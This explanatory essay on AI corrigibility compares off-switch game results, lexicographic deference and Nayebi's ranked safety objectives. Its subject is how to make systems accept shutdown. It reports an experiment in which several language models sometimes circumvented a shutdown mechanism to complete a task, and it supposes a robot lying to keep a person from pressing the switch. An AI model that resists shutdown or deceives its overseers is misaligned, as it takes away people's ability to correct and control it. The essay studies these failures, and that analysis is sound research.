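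Astral Codex Ten notes that present-day systems learn by gradually adjusting their behaviour, and designers have no obvious place to insert uncertainty about a goal. Russell objects that this is true only of AI based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that people can program more directly.

The proofs for the signalling game assume that the person and the robot share a correct prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. The proofs make the case for deference more realistic, but this assumption leaves Carey's and Yudkowsky's objections unanswered, because a robot that has learned the wrong thing may still be too certain to defer.

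People's incomplete preferences can also make a robot defer less. If the woman torn between two careers reverses her choices and the robot treats the reversals as mistakes, it will set e too high and may stop deferring to her in matters where her judgement is good. If she can answer that neither option is better, the robot doesn't have to make this inference.

### Ranking deference above the task

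A different approach is to take deference out of the utility function that the robot learns. Benavoli and colleagues do this in their paper on incomplete preferences, using a lexicographic utility that ranks following the person's instruction about shutting down above everything else. No task is then valuable enough to make the robot disobey. If the robot instead got an ordinary bonus of 100 for obeying, a task worth 150 would be enough to make it disobey.

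As a reason for concern, they cite an experiment in which several large language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over a user's messages. These models are not value learners with an explicit posterior, so the experiment doesn't test the off-switch game. But it does suggest that telling a system which instruction has priority may not be enough to make the system follow that instruction first.

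A rule that makes a robot put obedience first must also cover interference with the person's choice. If obeying "carry on" and obeying "shut down" count equally, the robot's task still gives it a reason to persuade the person to say "carry on", perhaps by lying.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, deals with this by giving the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: defer to the person, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects (using a version of Turner's penalty) and do the task. The term *corrigible* comes from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, neither stops people from pressing its off switch nor causes them to press it, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its goal.

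The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five objectives, with weights far enough apart to enforce their order. Suppose the task scores between −10 and 10, with a weight of 1, and deference scores 1 if the agent defers and −1 if it doesn't, with a weight of 80. An agent that acts without permission could then gain at most 20 on the task but would lose 160 on deference. Nayebi proves that in a single decision, with suitable weights, the agent always waits for permission, no matter how confident it is, how often the person errs, or what each of them can observe. The drone would therefore consult its owner about the shed even at a probability of 0.999.

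This avoids the problem of fully updated deference, because the posterior has no effect on whether the agent defers. It also avoids a problem that Nayebi cites from a 2025 study by Garber and colleagues, which found that when the person and the robot see different things, giving the person more information can make an ordinary value learner less willing to wait.

The guarantees are weaker when the agent has to learn the five objectives or make many decisions. For a single decision, the probability of a failure is at most proportional to the errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning. This bound is reassuring when the errors are small, but a sign error in the first objective would be very large and would make avoiding deference the agent's strongest motive. For many decisions, the theorem requires every safety margin to exceed a bound on what the agent could gain later. Given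 the required order of the weights, this is possible only if the agent values each step less than about a ninth as much as the one before, and few useful agents would be that short-sighted.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so an agent can defer perfectly and still leave people worse off. To guarantee that people don't lose on average from a single decision, Nayebi assumes that the person presses the switch whenever the act looks worse than shutting down, and that shutting down does no harm on average. A surgical robot halfway through an operation would violate the second assumption.

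| Approach | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, with a rational person (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Deferring is never worse than acting or switching off | The person judges correctly, and the robot can learn about U only from their choice |
| Uncertainty, with a person who errs (Wängberg and colleagues, Benavoli and colleagues) | The robot defers while it expects the person's choice to do better than its own | The robot's posterior and its estimate of the person's errors are accurate |
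| Hard-coded shutdown (Carey) | In the example, a positive result even if the reward function has a sign error | The robot can't avoid or remove the switch |
| Deference as a separate objective with top priority (Nayebi) | The agent waits for permission however confident it is | The agent has learned the safety objectives accurately |

An agent that puts deference first will obey the wrong person as readily as the right one. An autonomous car designed this way would stop in traffic because a toddler pressed the off switch. A car that is uncertain about utility handles this case well, since it can recognize that the toddler's choice is poor evidence about which action is best. If the designers remove that judgement from the car, they have to decide in advance who may use the switch and when.
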